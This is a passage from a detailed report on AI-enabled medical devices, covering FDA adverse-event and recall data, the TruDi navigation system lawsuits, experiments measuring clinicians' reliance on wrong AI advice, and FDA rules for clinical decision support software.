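| 16 other codes | Various | 167 | 100% |

The four largest codes account for 82 percent of the reports, and it takes twelve codes to reach 98 percent. Since one code can cover several devices, four devices cannot account for 98 percent. The comparison with other devices is also doubtful, because the 85 percent figure presumably comes from the same method.

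Even after the correction, the reports are concentrated in a few products. Two products account for 63 percent of this sample, and a single mammography device accounted for 69 percent of the sample that Lyell's group studied. Babic and colleagues stress that this concentration may not reflect badly on the products, since their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

Most of the 823 devices must have had no reports, although the dataset's description could suggest that each had at least one. Two products account for 594 of the reports, so the remaining 349 can involve at most 349 other devices.

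Babic and colleagues cite "Correia et al." for the finding that user errors are particularly likely to cause harm. The reference leads to the 266-report study by Lyell's group, which covers the same years, so the citation is almost certainly a mistake. Readers who take it for a separate study will count the same evidence twice.

### Why the counts run from 266 to 1,401

Five teams have published counts of reports on machine-learning devices, and the largest is more than five times the smallest.

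| Team | Reports | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Lyell's group | 266 | Reports submitted from January 2015 to October 2021. The team took 508 products from journal articles and a radiology database, and searched by FDA number, then by name. |
| Handley and colleagues | 429 | Reports on devices that use AI or machine learning, which the team reviewed for signs that the AI was involved. |
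| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 489 | Reports in MAUDE on 3 November 2024. The team took 691 devices, cleared from September 1995 to July 2023, from the FDA's list and searched by FDA number. |
| Babic and colleagues | 943 | Reports from 2010 to 2023. The team took 823 devices cleared in those years and linked them through the FDA's clearance and reporting files. |
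| Reuters | At least 1,401 | Reports filed from 2021 to October 2025 on devices from the FDA's list of 1,357. |

The lists of AI devices are one source of disagreement. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes searches for AI devices and related adverse events in the United States, Europe and Australia. The standard naming systems for medical devices have no term for AI, so most databases cannot filter for it. The FDA keeps a separate list, but Ong and colleagues found the threshold for inclusion unclear and doubted that some devices belonged there. According to Reuters, the agency builds the list by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms and does not consider it comprehensive. A manufacturer that describes its product as AI for marketing reasons may therefore get onto the list more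 easily than one that uses a trained model without calling it AI.

Matching reports to devices is also difficult. Few reports include an FDA number, so a search by number alone will miss many of them. A search by name finds more, but it also returns reports on unrelated products and older versions. Ong and colleagues point out that product names can differ between countries and change between a clinical study and the product's launch. Some devices were also on sale for years before their manufacturers added AI, so a search by name needs a cut-off date. Lyell's group used the date of approval, which works only if the approval covered the machine-learning version.

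Ong and colleagues tried automated language processing, but it was not accurate enough for such complex reports. They screened the reports by hand instead, and read a sample when there were too many to read them all.

Reuters found more reports in under five years than Babic and colleagues found in fourteen, but it searched for more devices and covered a later period.

Whether a search includes a few heavily reported products matters more than any of this. The mammography device in the study by Lyell's group had 184 reports. In the table by Babic and colleagues, only the product codes for the mass spectrometer and the glucose monitor have at least that many. HeartFlow's code ranks third, and the fourth code has 81 reports. If the mammography device has a single product code, at least 103 of its reports must be missing from the Babic sample, which is larger and covers all the same years. Babic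 and colleagues left out devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. The mammography device may have been one of these, or it may have been missing from the FDA's list.

The Dario glucose monitor supplied 29 percent of the reports that Babic and colleagues found, while Lyell's group had excluded glucose meters. The sample of 489 reports also cannot include all the Dario reports in the sample of 943. The smaller sample contains 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death, while the Dario monitor alone accounts for 42 injuries in the larger one.

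The share of devices with any reports varies much less, and was about 5 percent in three studies that used different methods. Lyell's group found reports on 25 of its 508 products (4.9 percent). The benefit-risk study found them for 36 of 691 devices (5.2 percent), and Ren and colleagues, who searched MAUDE by manufacturer and device name up to August 2024, found them for 52 of 903 (5.8 percent). The lists overlap, and Lyell's group had left out five products.

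Newer devices are even less likely to have a report. In the benefit-risk study, 2.0 percent of devices cleared in 2021 or later had one, compared with 7.1 percent of earlier devices. Some of the gap must come from the newer devices' shorter time on the market, since the researchers searched for reports on all the devices on the same day. Most devices being added to the FDA's list therefore have no reports in MAUDE.

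## Recalls, an FDA warning letter and a press investigation

Of the 903 AI-enabled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 43 had been recalled, and 29 of those 43 had no report in MAUDE. Their search by manufacturer and device name may have missed some reports, but probably not enough to explain all 29 cases.

### What recall records give as the cause

In a recall, a company withdraws or corrects a product already on sale that the FDA considers to violate the law. The correction can be a software update, after which hospitals keep using the product. Companies start almost all recalls themselves.

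Each record in the FDA's recall database has a field headed "FDA Determined Cause". Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that the manufacturer mainly provides the analysis behind this field, and the FDA checks that its reasoning makes sense. The listed cause is therefore less independent of the manufacturer than the heading suggests, although researchers reading a MAUDE narrative usually lack even that check.

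Chen and colleagues compared 162 recalls of AI devices with recalls of other devices. All the devices had 510(k) clearance, the FDA's usual route to market, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

| Cause on record | All other 510(k) devices (43,100 recalls) | Software-related devices (9,639 recalls) | AI devices (162 recalls) |
|---|---|---|---|
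| Software, all causes | 9% | 39% | 46% |
| Device design | 14% | 15% | 8% |
| Still under investigation by the company | 9% | 6% | 23% |
| Use error | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

Software accounted for 75 of the AI recalls, 68 of which were classified as "software design". Use error accounted for two. Companies were still investigating another 37, so software's final share could be between 46 and 69 percent.

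Use error is rare in all three groups, probably because a recall corrects a product. If a program measures a tumour wrongly and a radiologist accepts the measurement, the company can correct only the program. A user's mistake presumably enters the records only when the company changes the design or the instructions to prevent it, so the 1 percent figure does not show how often users make mistakes.

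The term "software design" could cover a crash or a confusing screen as well as a wrong answer from a trained model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the public records lack detail on software faults and on how people interact with the devices.

### Early recalls and missing clinical studies

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) used broader categories of cause, none of them for use errors. It matched 950 AI devices to the recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, counting a recall twice if it covered two devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182, or 60 percent. Lyell's group classed only 9 percent of its MAUDE events as algorithm errors. The two shares measure different things, because a company may file many reports on one broken machine but needs only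 one recall to correct a fault in thousands of units. Still, the recalls suggest that wrong results are a more common fault than the reports alone indicate.

Seventy-nine of the recalls (43 percent) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices according to Lee and colleagues. They appear to be comparing the share of recalls that came early, not a device's chance of being recalled, although Reuters later described the result as twice the "recall rate". AI devices also tend to be new, and a device cleared less than a year ago can only have had an early recall. Allowing for these short histories, Lee and colleagues separately estimated that 3.4 percent of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2 percent within five, so the first year still accounts for about two-fifths of the five-year total.

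Many recalls also stay open for a long time. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. According to the FDA, an open recall means the company has not yet corrected or removed every product, so some clinicians may have kept using uncorrected ones.

Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. Ren and colleagues found a weaker link. In their sample, companies had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. After adjustment, devices missing information about such studies had an estimated 39 percent higher hazard of recall, but plausible values ranged from a 16 percent reduction to a 252 percent increase.

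### Did use problems trigger recalls?

Ren and colleagues state in their abstract that "use-related deviations most often triggered recalls", but their data do not support this. The claim seems to contradict the two recalls for use error that Chen and colleagues found, but Ren and colleagues took the problems they counted from MAUDE reports and European safety notices, not from the causes in the recall records. They found usage problems on file for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, software problems for 11 and output problems for 10. A device with a usage problem on file would count among the 12 even if the company had recalled it for a faulty battery.

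The order of events is also uncertain, because the analysis records only whether a device ever had a usage problem on file, so a recall could have prompted the report. Some of the link with the European notices may be circular, since a company correcting a product worldwide may issue both a US recall and a European safety notice for the same fault.

Of the 31 devices with a recorded usage problem, 39 percent had a recall, compared with 29 percent of the 38 devices with a software problem. In the study's model, the hazard of recall was 3.3 times as high for devices with usage problems, with a plausible range of 0.97 to 10.7. Usage problems may well be a warning sign for recalls, but the study does not establish that they caused any.

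### The FDA's letter on brain-artery software

The FDA can also warn clinicians about a product that works as designed. In April 2022 it did so for software that looks for blockages in the large arteries of the brain, a common cause of stroke. *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), the FDA's letter to healthcare providers, explains that the software only prioritizes scans, flagging those with a suspected blockage so that specialists can look at them sooner. Every scan stays in the queue for a physician to read.

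If the software misses a blockage, the patient loses the head start but should still get a diagnosis when the physician reads the scan. This protection fails if the treating team makes an omission error by assuming an unflagged scan is clear. The team may also misunderstand which arteries the software covers. Some products do not evaluate every large artery in the brain, so the absence of a flag gives no information about a blockage in an artery they do not cover.

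Neither mistake requires a software defect. The letter therefore deals with misplaced trust more directly than any of the common problem codes in MAUDE, but it offers little evidence. The FDA cited unspecified information from everyday practice suggesting that providers might misunderstand the software's purpose. It did not describe a patient or hospital or say how many clinicians were misinformed, and it presented harm only as a possibility. A team's misunderstanding of the software may also cause no harm if the radiologist still reads the scan promptly.

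Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, thought that any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient with little time. This is plausible, since stroke treatment is urgent and the software flags a scan before the radiologist reads it, but he gave it as an opinion, without data.

Lyell's group found no report of such an event, but its search ended in October 2021, about six months before the letter. The letter also asked providers to report problems with the software. Hardian Health's search found no reports on 83 devices that flag urgent scans, a group that probably includes these products. If so, the request seems to have had little effect. In July 2023 the FDA added a link to a study of how the software performs in practice but did not change its recommendations.

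### Reports on the TruDi navigation system

Surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System to see where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the system's software would use machine learning. In a February 2026 investigation, Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since.

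According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case a surgeon punctured the base of the skull, and two patients had strokes after injury to a major artery.

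Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation in which something went wrong. It also said there was "no credible evidence" connecting the system or its AI to the alleged injuries. Reuters cautioned that the role of AI in the events was unclear.

Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in roughly four years), about a ninefold increase. However, nobody has published the number of operations, and sales of a new product often grow. If, hypothetically, surgeons used TruDi four times as often in the later period, reports per operation would have only a little more than doubled.

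Reporting probably became more likely. The injuries after 2021 may have started or extended the duty, described earlier, to report harmless malfunctions of the same kind. In September 2023, Acclarent wrote to customers about a fault in the system and asked them to report any adverse reactions or quality problems. Acclarent changed owners in 2024.

These effects apply less to injuries, because companies have to report a serious injury regardless of earlier events. Injury reports rose from one in three years to at least 10 in four, but the starting figure is too small for a reliable comparison, since one more report before 2021 would have halved the proportional increase.

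The Reuters article cannot have inflated these counts, because it appeared after the reports in them, but it may affect future counts. The law firm Morgan & Morgan is already looking for clients among TruDi patients, and its page *Dangerous Medical Device Recall* refers to recent news accounts of strokes. The page also mistakenly gives the number of the 2023 recall to one that began in October 2025.

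### Wrong displays before and after the machine learning

TruDi could display an instrument incorrectly even before it had any machine learning. In March 2019 Acclarent recalled three lots of a suction instrument because a calibration fault made the system display the wrong tip angle, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0826-2020* (2020), a copy of the FDA's data. In November 2021 Acclarent recalled 1,543 suction instruments because of another calibration fault.

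The 2023 fault did involve software. When surgeons used certain curettes (scraping instruments) with version 2.3.1, the screen showed the tip in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists "Software Design Change" as the cause, and cerebrospinal fluid leaks and damage to the base of the skull among the possible results. Acclarent told hospitals to stop using these curettes with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2. The October 2025 recall, described in RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025), concerned 1,198 adapters that could make the system inaccurate when combined with certain versions of its patient tracker.

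The machine-learning function also probably had little to do with locating instruments. According to an Acclarent post that Reuters cites, the algorithm identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Futurism's *Cut Carotids* goes further, describing the AI as confirming the position of devices inside the head. Integra's denial is therefore more convincing for the AI than for the navigation system as a whole, since Acclarent's recalls concerned displays that could lead to some of the same injuries.

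However, the plaintiffs' argument does not depend entirely on the trained model. One plaintiff claims that the product was "arguably safer" before the software changes that added AI. An update that adds a path-planning feature could break another part of the program, and the 2023 recall shows that a software change did cause a wrong display. But the FDA's record does not mention machine learning, and the recall covers curettes, whereas the lawsuits concern operations in which surgeons widen the sinuses with a balloon.

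### Could a surgeon have noticed?

RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) reproduces Acclarent's explanation of the danger in the 2021 recall. The explanation begins "If the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error" and lists possible damage to the carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, and to the optic nerve. The surgeon's reliance on the display is thus one step in the harm that the company foresaw. The text does not report an operation in which this harm occurred or explain how a surgeon would detect the error.

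Erin Ralph's case shows how hard this is to settle. In June 2022 the surgeon Marc Dean operated on her sinuses in Fort Worth, Texas, using TruDi to confirm the position of his instruments. She alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" him and that an injury to her carotid artery led to a stroke. Her lawyer said in court that, according to Dean's records, he "had no idea" he was close to that artery. Reuters could not examine the records because a court order protects them.

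If the lawyer's description is accurate, Dean could have followed a wrong display, misread a correct one, or judged the instrument's position mainly by other means. Only the first would be a commission error, and automation bias would be a fair explanation for it only if he had discounted some other sign of where the instrument was.

A recording of the screen, or a test of the same instruments and software soon after the operation, would help distinguish between these possibilities more than the surgeon's recollection would. Dean had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 from the company through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. This relationship might make him reluctant to blame the product, though any surgeon whose patient is injured has a reason to blame it. His attorney told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the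 litigation.

### The two lawsuits

Ralph is suing Acclarent and other defendants in Dallas County District Court. The second plaintiff, Donna Fernihough, had a stroke on the day of her May 2023 operation, during which one of her carotid arteries allegedly "blew". She sued Acclarent and several manufacturers in federal court in Fort Worth. She alleges that Acclarent knew or should have known that the AI made the system inconsistent and inaccurate, and that the company's president at the time wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool".

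Dean performed both operations, so the two strokes cannot separate the effect of the device from anything particular to one surgeon's practice.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and argues that it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. The FDA's recall record gives this argument some support, since it lists another company, Biosense Webster, as the original applicant for clearance. The record also lists Acclarent under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer", but that heading does not distinguish between the two roles.

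Both cases were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026, and no ruling or settlement seems to have become public since. TruDi remains on the market. Integra LifeSciences (2026) announced in October that it would show the system at a conference of ear, nose and throat surgeons in Los Angeles.

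## Experiments that measure reliance on wrong output

The lawsuits over TruDi may never establish whether the display misled the surgeon, because nobody can repeat the operations without it. In an experiment, researchers can pick cases with a known right answer, give some clinicians a wrong output, and have others work on the same cases without the device. If the groups are otherwise alike, any difference in their error rates comes from the output or from chance.

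### The reliance effect

That difference is the reliance effect:

reliance effect = share of wrong decisions with wrong advice − share of wrong decisions with no advice

Suppose 40 emergency physicians look at the same head scan, which shows no bleeding. Twenty use software that wrongly flags a bleed, and 9 of them withhold a clot-dissolving drug that the patient needs. The other 20 have no software, and 3 of them withhold the drug because they mistake a shadow for blood.

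9/20 − 3/20 = 45% − 15% = 30 percentage points

This is the effect for commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong output. Nine physicians followed the flag, but about three of them would probably have made the same mistake without it.

For omission errors, the wrong output is a missing warning. Suppose another scan shows a small bleed that the software fails to flag. Eight of the 20 physicians using the software miss the bleed, compared with 5 of the 20 working without it.

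8/20 − 5/20 = 40% − 25% = 15 percentage points

Many published experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, which usually gives a larger difference. If 20 more physicians saw the first scan with a correct output and one (5%) withheld the drug, the difference would be 45% − 5%, or 40 percentage points. The extra 10 points are help that the physicians lost when the software failed, not harm from following the wrong advice.

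### Wrong advice compared with no advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The researchers planted no errors, so any wrong answers from CORA were its own mistakes. Physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

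The reliance effect, calculated from the published counts, was 18 percentage points. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Before seeing its answer, physicians were right in 48 of these and wrong in 44. After seeing it, they switched to a wrong answer in 17 of the 48 and corrected none of the 44, so the share of wrong decisions rose from 48 to 66 percent (61 of 92). Physicians also gave up six right answers after CORA had answered correctly, and wrong advice cannot explain those changes.

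When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, 15 of 23 switched if they judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, compared with 2 of 25 if they judged that none did. The citations may have persuaded them, but physicians already inclined to switch may also have read the citations more generously. *From model failure to system harm* describes a larger experiment in which systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

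Chanda and colleagues do not think their physicians showed automation bias, which they define as accepting nearly all advice, right or wrong. The physicians kept 65 percent of their right answers when CORA disagreed. The usual definition is less strict, but even by that definition the 17 errors are not all clear examples, because a physician who read the cited sources and was still wrong had done some checking.

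In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen family physicians in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A random draw decided in which consultations the physicians saw suggestions from an AI assistant. The assistant also ran hidden in the other consultations, so the researchers could count how often a physician agreed with a wrong suggestion without having seen it.

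After adjustment for physician and case, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant in 55.8 percent of consultations in which they saw its wrong suggestion and in 38.8 percent of those in which they did not. The 17-point difference is close to the 18 points in the dermatology study, but it could plausibly be due to chance (P = .09). Physicians probably agreed with the assistant so often without seeing its suggestion because the researchers chose hard cases and because the assistant worked only from the physician's conversation, so a question the physician forgot to ask could mislead both. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

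In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked a harmless vessel. Before the first session, the researchers showed the radiologists five cases in which the software was right, partly to build their trust in it.

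The three least experienced readers, all residents, recommended follow-up tests for 10 of 30 false findings when they read alone and for 22 of 30 when they used the software. If every such test counts as a wrong decision, the reliance effect was 40 percentage points. The three most experienced readers recommended tests for 11 of 30 alone and 9 of 30 with the software. With three readers in each group, one unusual reader could change these figures considerably.

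Two radiologists told the researchers that they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the software had marked, even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. Someone reading a report of such a case could easily mistake it for automation bias, although the radiologist did not trust the software.

The effect can also be small. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment that included students, accuracy fell by 4.8 points after participants saw wrong AI feedback, and by 9.6 points among students.

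None of this gives much evidence about omission errors. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of false findings but not of missed aneurysms, although many of their readers showed little concern about what the software might miss. Older research on mammography software does cover omissions, and according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided.

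### Wrong advice compared with correct advice

The most often quoted figures come from an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

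*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that the starting figures of about 80 percent are for mammograms with correct suggestions. Some of the 60-point fall among inexperienced readers therefore comes from losing the help of correct suggestions, and the published comparison does not separate this from the effect of relying on wrong ones.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that has the same limitation. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic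 reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those with unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7).

The reliance effect in this trial could be larger or smaller than 14 points. The comparison with correct advice probably exaggerates it. But the score covers all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three flawed ones, the loss on those was about 28 points. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians in the error group may never have seen a wrong recommendation.

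In a third experiment of this type, wrong AI estimates affected early-stage residents much more than advanced ones. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast cases as text, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Some estimates agreed with expert opinion and others were designed to conflict with it. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3 percent of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3 percent with a wrong one. Advanced residents did so in 90.7 and 89.3 percent.

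Among the language-model experiments, the cancer cases come closest to an omission error. Early-stage residents managed 48 percent of the cancers correctly when the risk estimate was wrongly low, compared with 92 percent when it was right.

The table converts the main results into shares of wrong decisions.

| Experiment | With wrong advice | Comparison | In the comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
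| Chanda and colleagues | 66% | Same physicians before advice | 48% | 18 points |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 56% | Advice hidden | 39% | 17 points |
| Kim and colleagues, least experienced | 73% | Same readers without software | 33% | 40 points |
| Kim and colleagues, most experienced | 30% | Same readers without software | 37% | −7 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 80% | Correct advice | 20% | 60 points |
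| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 55% | Correct advice | 18% | 37 points |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-stage | 55% | Correct advice | 23% | 32 points |

The tasks differ too much to rank the results, and the figures from Cusacovich's group count only errors that matched the assistant's. Still, junior clinicians were more susceptible to wrong output in every experiment that split its results by experience. The FDA's form has no field for how experienced the device user was.

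### What a report would need to contain

Before anyone could call a reported event automation bias, the report would have to establish four facts.

| Fact | How experimenters know it | Whether reports contain it |
|---|---|---|
| The output that the device showed | They choose it or record it | Sometimes, as in the coronary CT false negative |
| The truth about the patient | They select cases with a known answer | Sometimes, usually because a later test or an injury revealed it |
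| What the clinician saw before and after the output | They control what is on the screen | Rarely, and then only in part |
| What the clinician would have decided alone | They have a comparison group, or record a decision before showing the output | In none of the narratives described earlier |

A manufacturer can often supply the device's output from its own logs. The correct finding tends to emerge only when something goes badly enough for doctors to look again, so it is more likely to be missing for harmless errors. The hospital would have to supply what the clinician saw, and it could check whether and when the physician opened the images. Published narratives rarely include this detail.

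No investigation can observe what a clinician would have decided alone. The nearest substitute is a decision that the clinician wrote down before the output appeared. Without it, a reader may be tempted to infer reliance from the fact that the clinician's decision matched the wrong output. The experiments suggest that this inference is often mistaken. The share of matching errors that the advice caused is roughly

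share caused by advice = reliance effect / share of wrong decisions with wrong advice

The software accounted for 17 of 61 errors (28 percent) on the dermatology questions and for 30 percent (17.0 / 55.8) in the simulated consultations. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of software for diagnosing lung tissue in which pathologists' diagnoses matched a wrong prediction 93 times. The same pathologists had already been wrong without the software in 81 of these cases, which leaves 12, or 13 percent. The software accounted for more than half of the errors only among the residents looking for aneurysms (12 of 22).

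The low shares come from experiments in which the software made its own mistakes. Software probably fails more often on cases that are also hard for people, so both can be wrong without the software influencing the clinician, while a planted error can fall on an easy case that the clinician would have got right. Errors in MAUDE are not planted, so the lower shares are probably the better guide, although reporters may be more likely to file a report if they suspect that the output misled someone. The calculation also leaves out clinicians who would have been wrong alone but might have reconsidered if the software had disagreed with them.

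### How staged cases differ from practice

Experiments are limited too, because nobody can be harmed in them and the researchers usually decide how often the output is wrong. Suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and for three of six cases in the Pakistani trial. In the lung pathology trial, where nobody planted errors, the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, or 2.3 percent. The 12 diagnoses that changed from right to wrong were 10 percent of those 120 and 0.2 percent of all assisted diagnoses.

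To estimate harm in practice, one would need

harm per 1,000 uses = 1,000 × share of outputs that are wrong × reliance effect × share of the resulting wrong decisions that cause harm

The experiments measure only the reliance effect. If a device is wrong in 2 percent of uses and the effect is 18 percentage points, it would cause 3.6 additional wrong decisions per 1,000 uses. If one in ten of those decisions harmed a patient, there would be about one injury in 2,800 uses, and if one in 100 did, about one in 28,000. Both harm rates are invented, and neither the experiments nor MAUDE can provide the real one.

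The reliance effect may also change with the error rate, since participants who see many errors may become wary, while a clinician whose software is almost always right may stop checking. Even frequent errors do not always make people cautious enough. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 recommendations each, 11 of them deliberately wrong, and told them after each one whether it was correct. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), even though they rated wrong ones as less trustworthy on average. They came from a paid online panel whose credentials nobody verified, and they were playing for points, so they may have taken less care than they would with a patient.

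Hospitals also have safeguards that most experiments leave out. A falsely reported aneurysm may lead to a further scan that shows nothing wrong, which costs money and causes worry but is far less serious than an operation. In breast screening, a second reader often checks the first reading. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers checking an AI's reading with those checking a person's. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the error. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8 percent versus 85.0 percent) because it raised more false alarms.

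## What the reporting rules leave out, and proposals to change them

Several of the experiments gave physicians written advice from a language model. If a hospital bought such a product, US law might not treat it as a medical device, in which case nobody would have to tell the FDA when a physician followed its wrong advice.

### Software that is not a device

The reporting duties in Part 803 apply only to medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 narrowed that term to exclude "certain medical software functions, including certain decision support software", according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The excluded functions include electronic health records that are equivalent to a paper chart. The FDA still receives some reports on health records, such as the 269 that Borycki and colleagues found from 2019 and 2020.

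In studies of health records, the events that came closest to showing reliance were those in which clinicians acted on wrong or missing drug information. Those narratives date from 2008 to 2010, and under the exclusion a vendor might not have to report a similar event today. The exclusion may have changed little in practice, because the FDA did not enforce the reporting requirement for health IT even then.

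Decision support software gives clinicians recommendations about a patient. Under the Act it is not a device if it passes four tests, all of which concern what the manufacturer intends the software to do:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
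3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

The FDA explains how it applies these tests in guidance it revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The table gives some of the agency's examples, taken from *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics' transcript of the reissued version.

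| What the software does | The FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows the guidelines behind them | Not a device | The clinician can review the basis |
| Suggests one approved antibiotic from symptoms and past treatment | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | Only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | Only one output is clinically appropriate |
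| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Device | The alarm is a specific, urgent output |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without disclosing which data it used | Device | The clinician cannot review the basis |
| Estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan | Device | It analyses an image |

Products like HeartFlow's therefore stay within the reporting system, as does software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals.

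### A test of whether clinicians can check

The FDA bases part of its reading of the fourth test on automation bias. According to the guidance, this bias increases when a clinician has no time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the test, no matter how well its recommendations are explained.

For other software, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the input data, and how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output alert the clinician to missing or unexpected patient data. The agency advises developers to put the most important information first, because too much detail can make a recommendation harder to review.

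Software can pass this test even if clinicians never review the basis for its advice, because it only has to make that review possible. The test is meant to prevent physicians from accepting wrong advice without reading its basis, but when this happens with exempt software, there is no duty to report it. In the dermatology experiment, physicians sometimes followed wrong answers even though the assistant cited its sources, so access to the evidence does not guarantee an independent judgement.

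The 2026 revision probably widened this gap. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a list of options to avoid regulation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Developers complained that this forced them to add options that made no medical sense. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is "clinically appropriate", a term it does not define. However, a clinician shown a single suggestion sees no alternatives that might prompt them to reconsider it, and if the FDA does not enforce device rules for the product, its maker has little reason to report the errors.

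### A wrong probability is not a malfunction

Some problems with regulated devices also stay out of MAUDE because no single case looks like a failure. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80 percent. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been right, since one in five patients with that risk should be healthy.

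If the device gives 100 patients the same 80 percent probability of disease and only 30 of them are ill, it is miscalibrated, meaning its probabilities do not match how often the disease occurs. With a well-calibrated device, an average of 80 in every 100 such patients would be ill, and chance alone would almost never bring the number below 65.

This comparison needs data on ill patients as well as healthy ones. Even many reports of false alarms could not replace it, because 100 of every 500 patients to whom a perfectly calibrated device assigned an 80 percent risk would be healthy.

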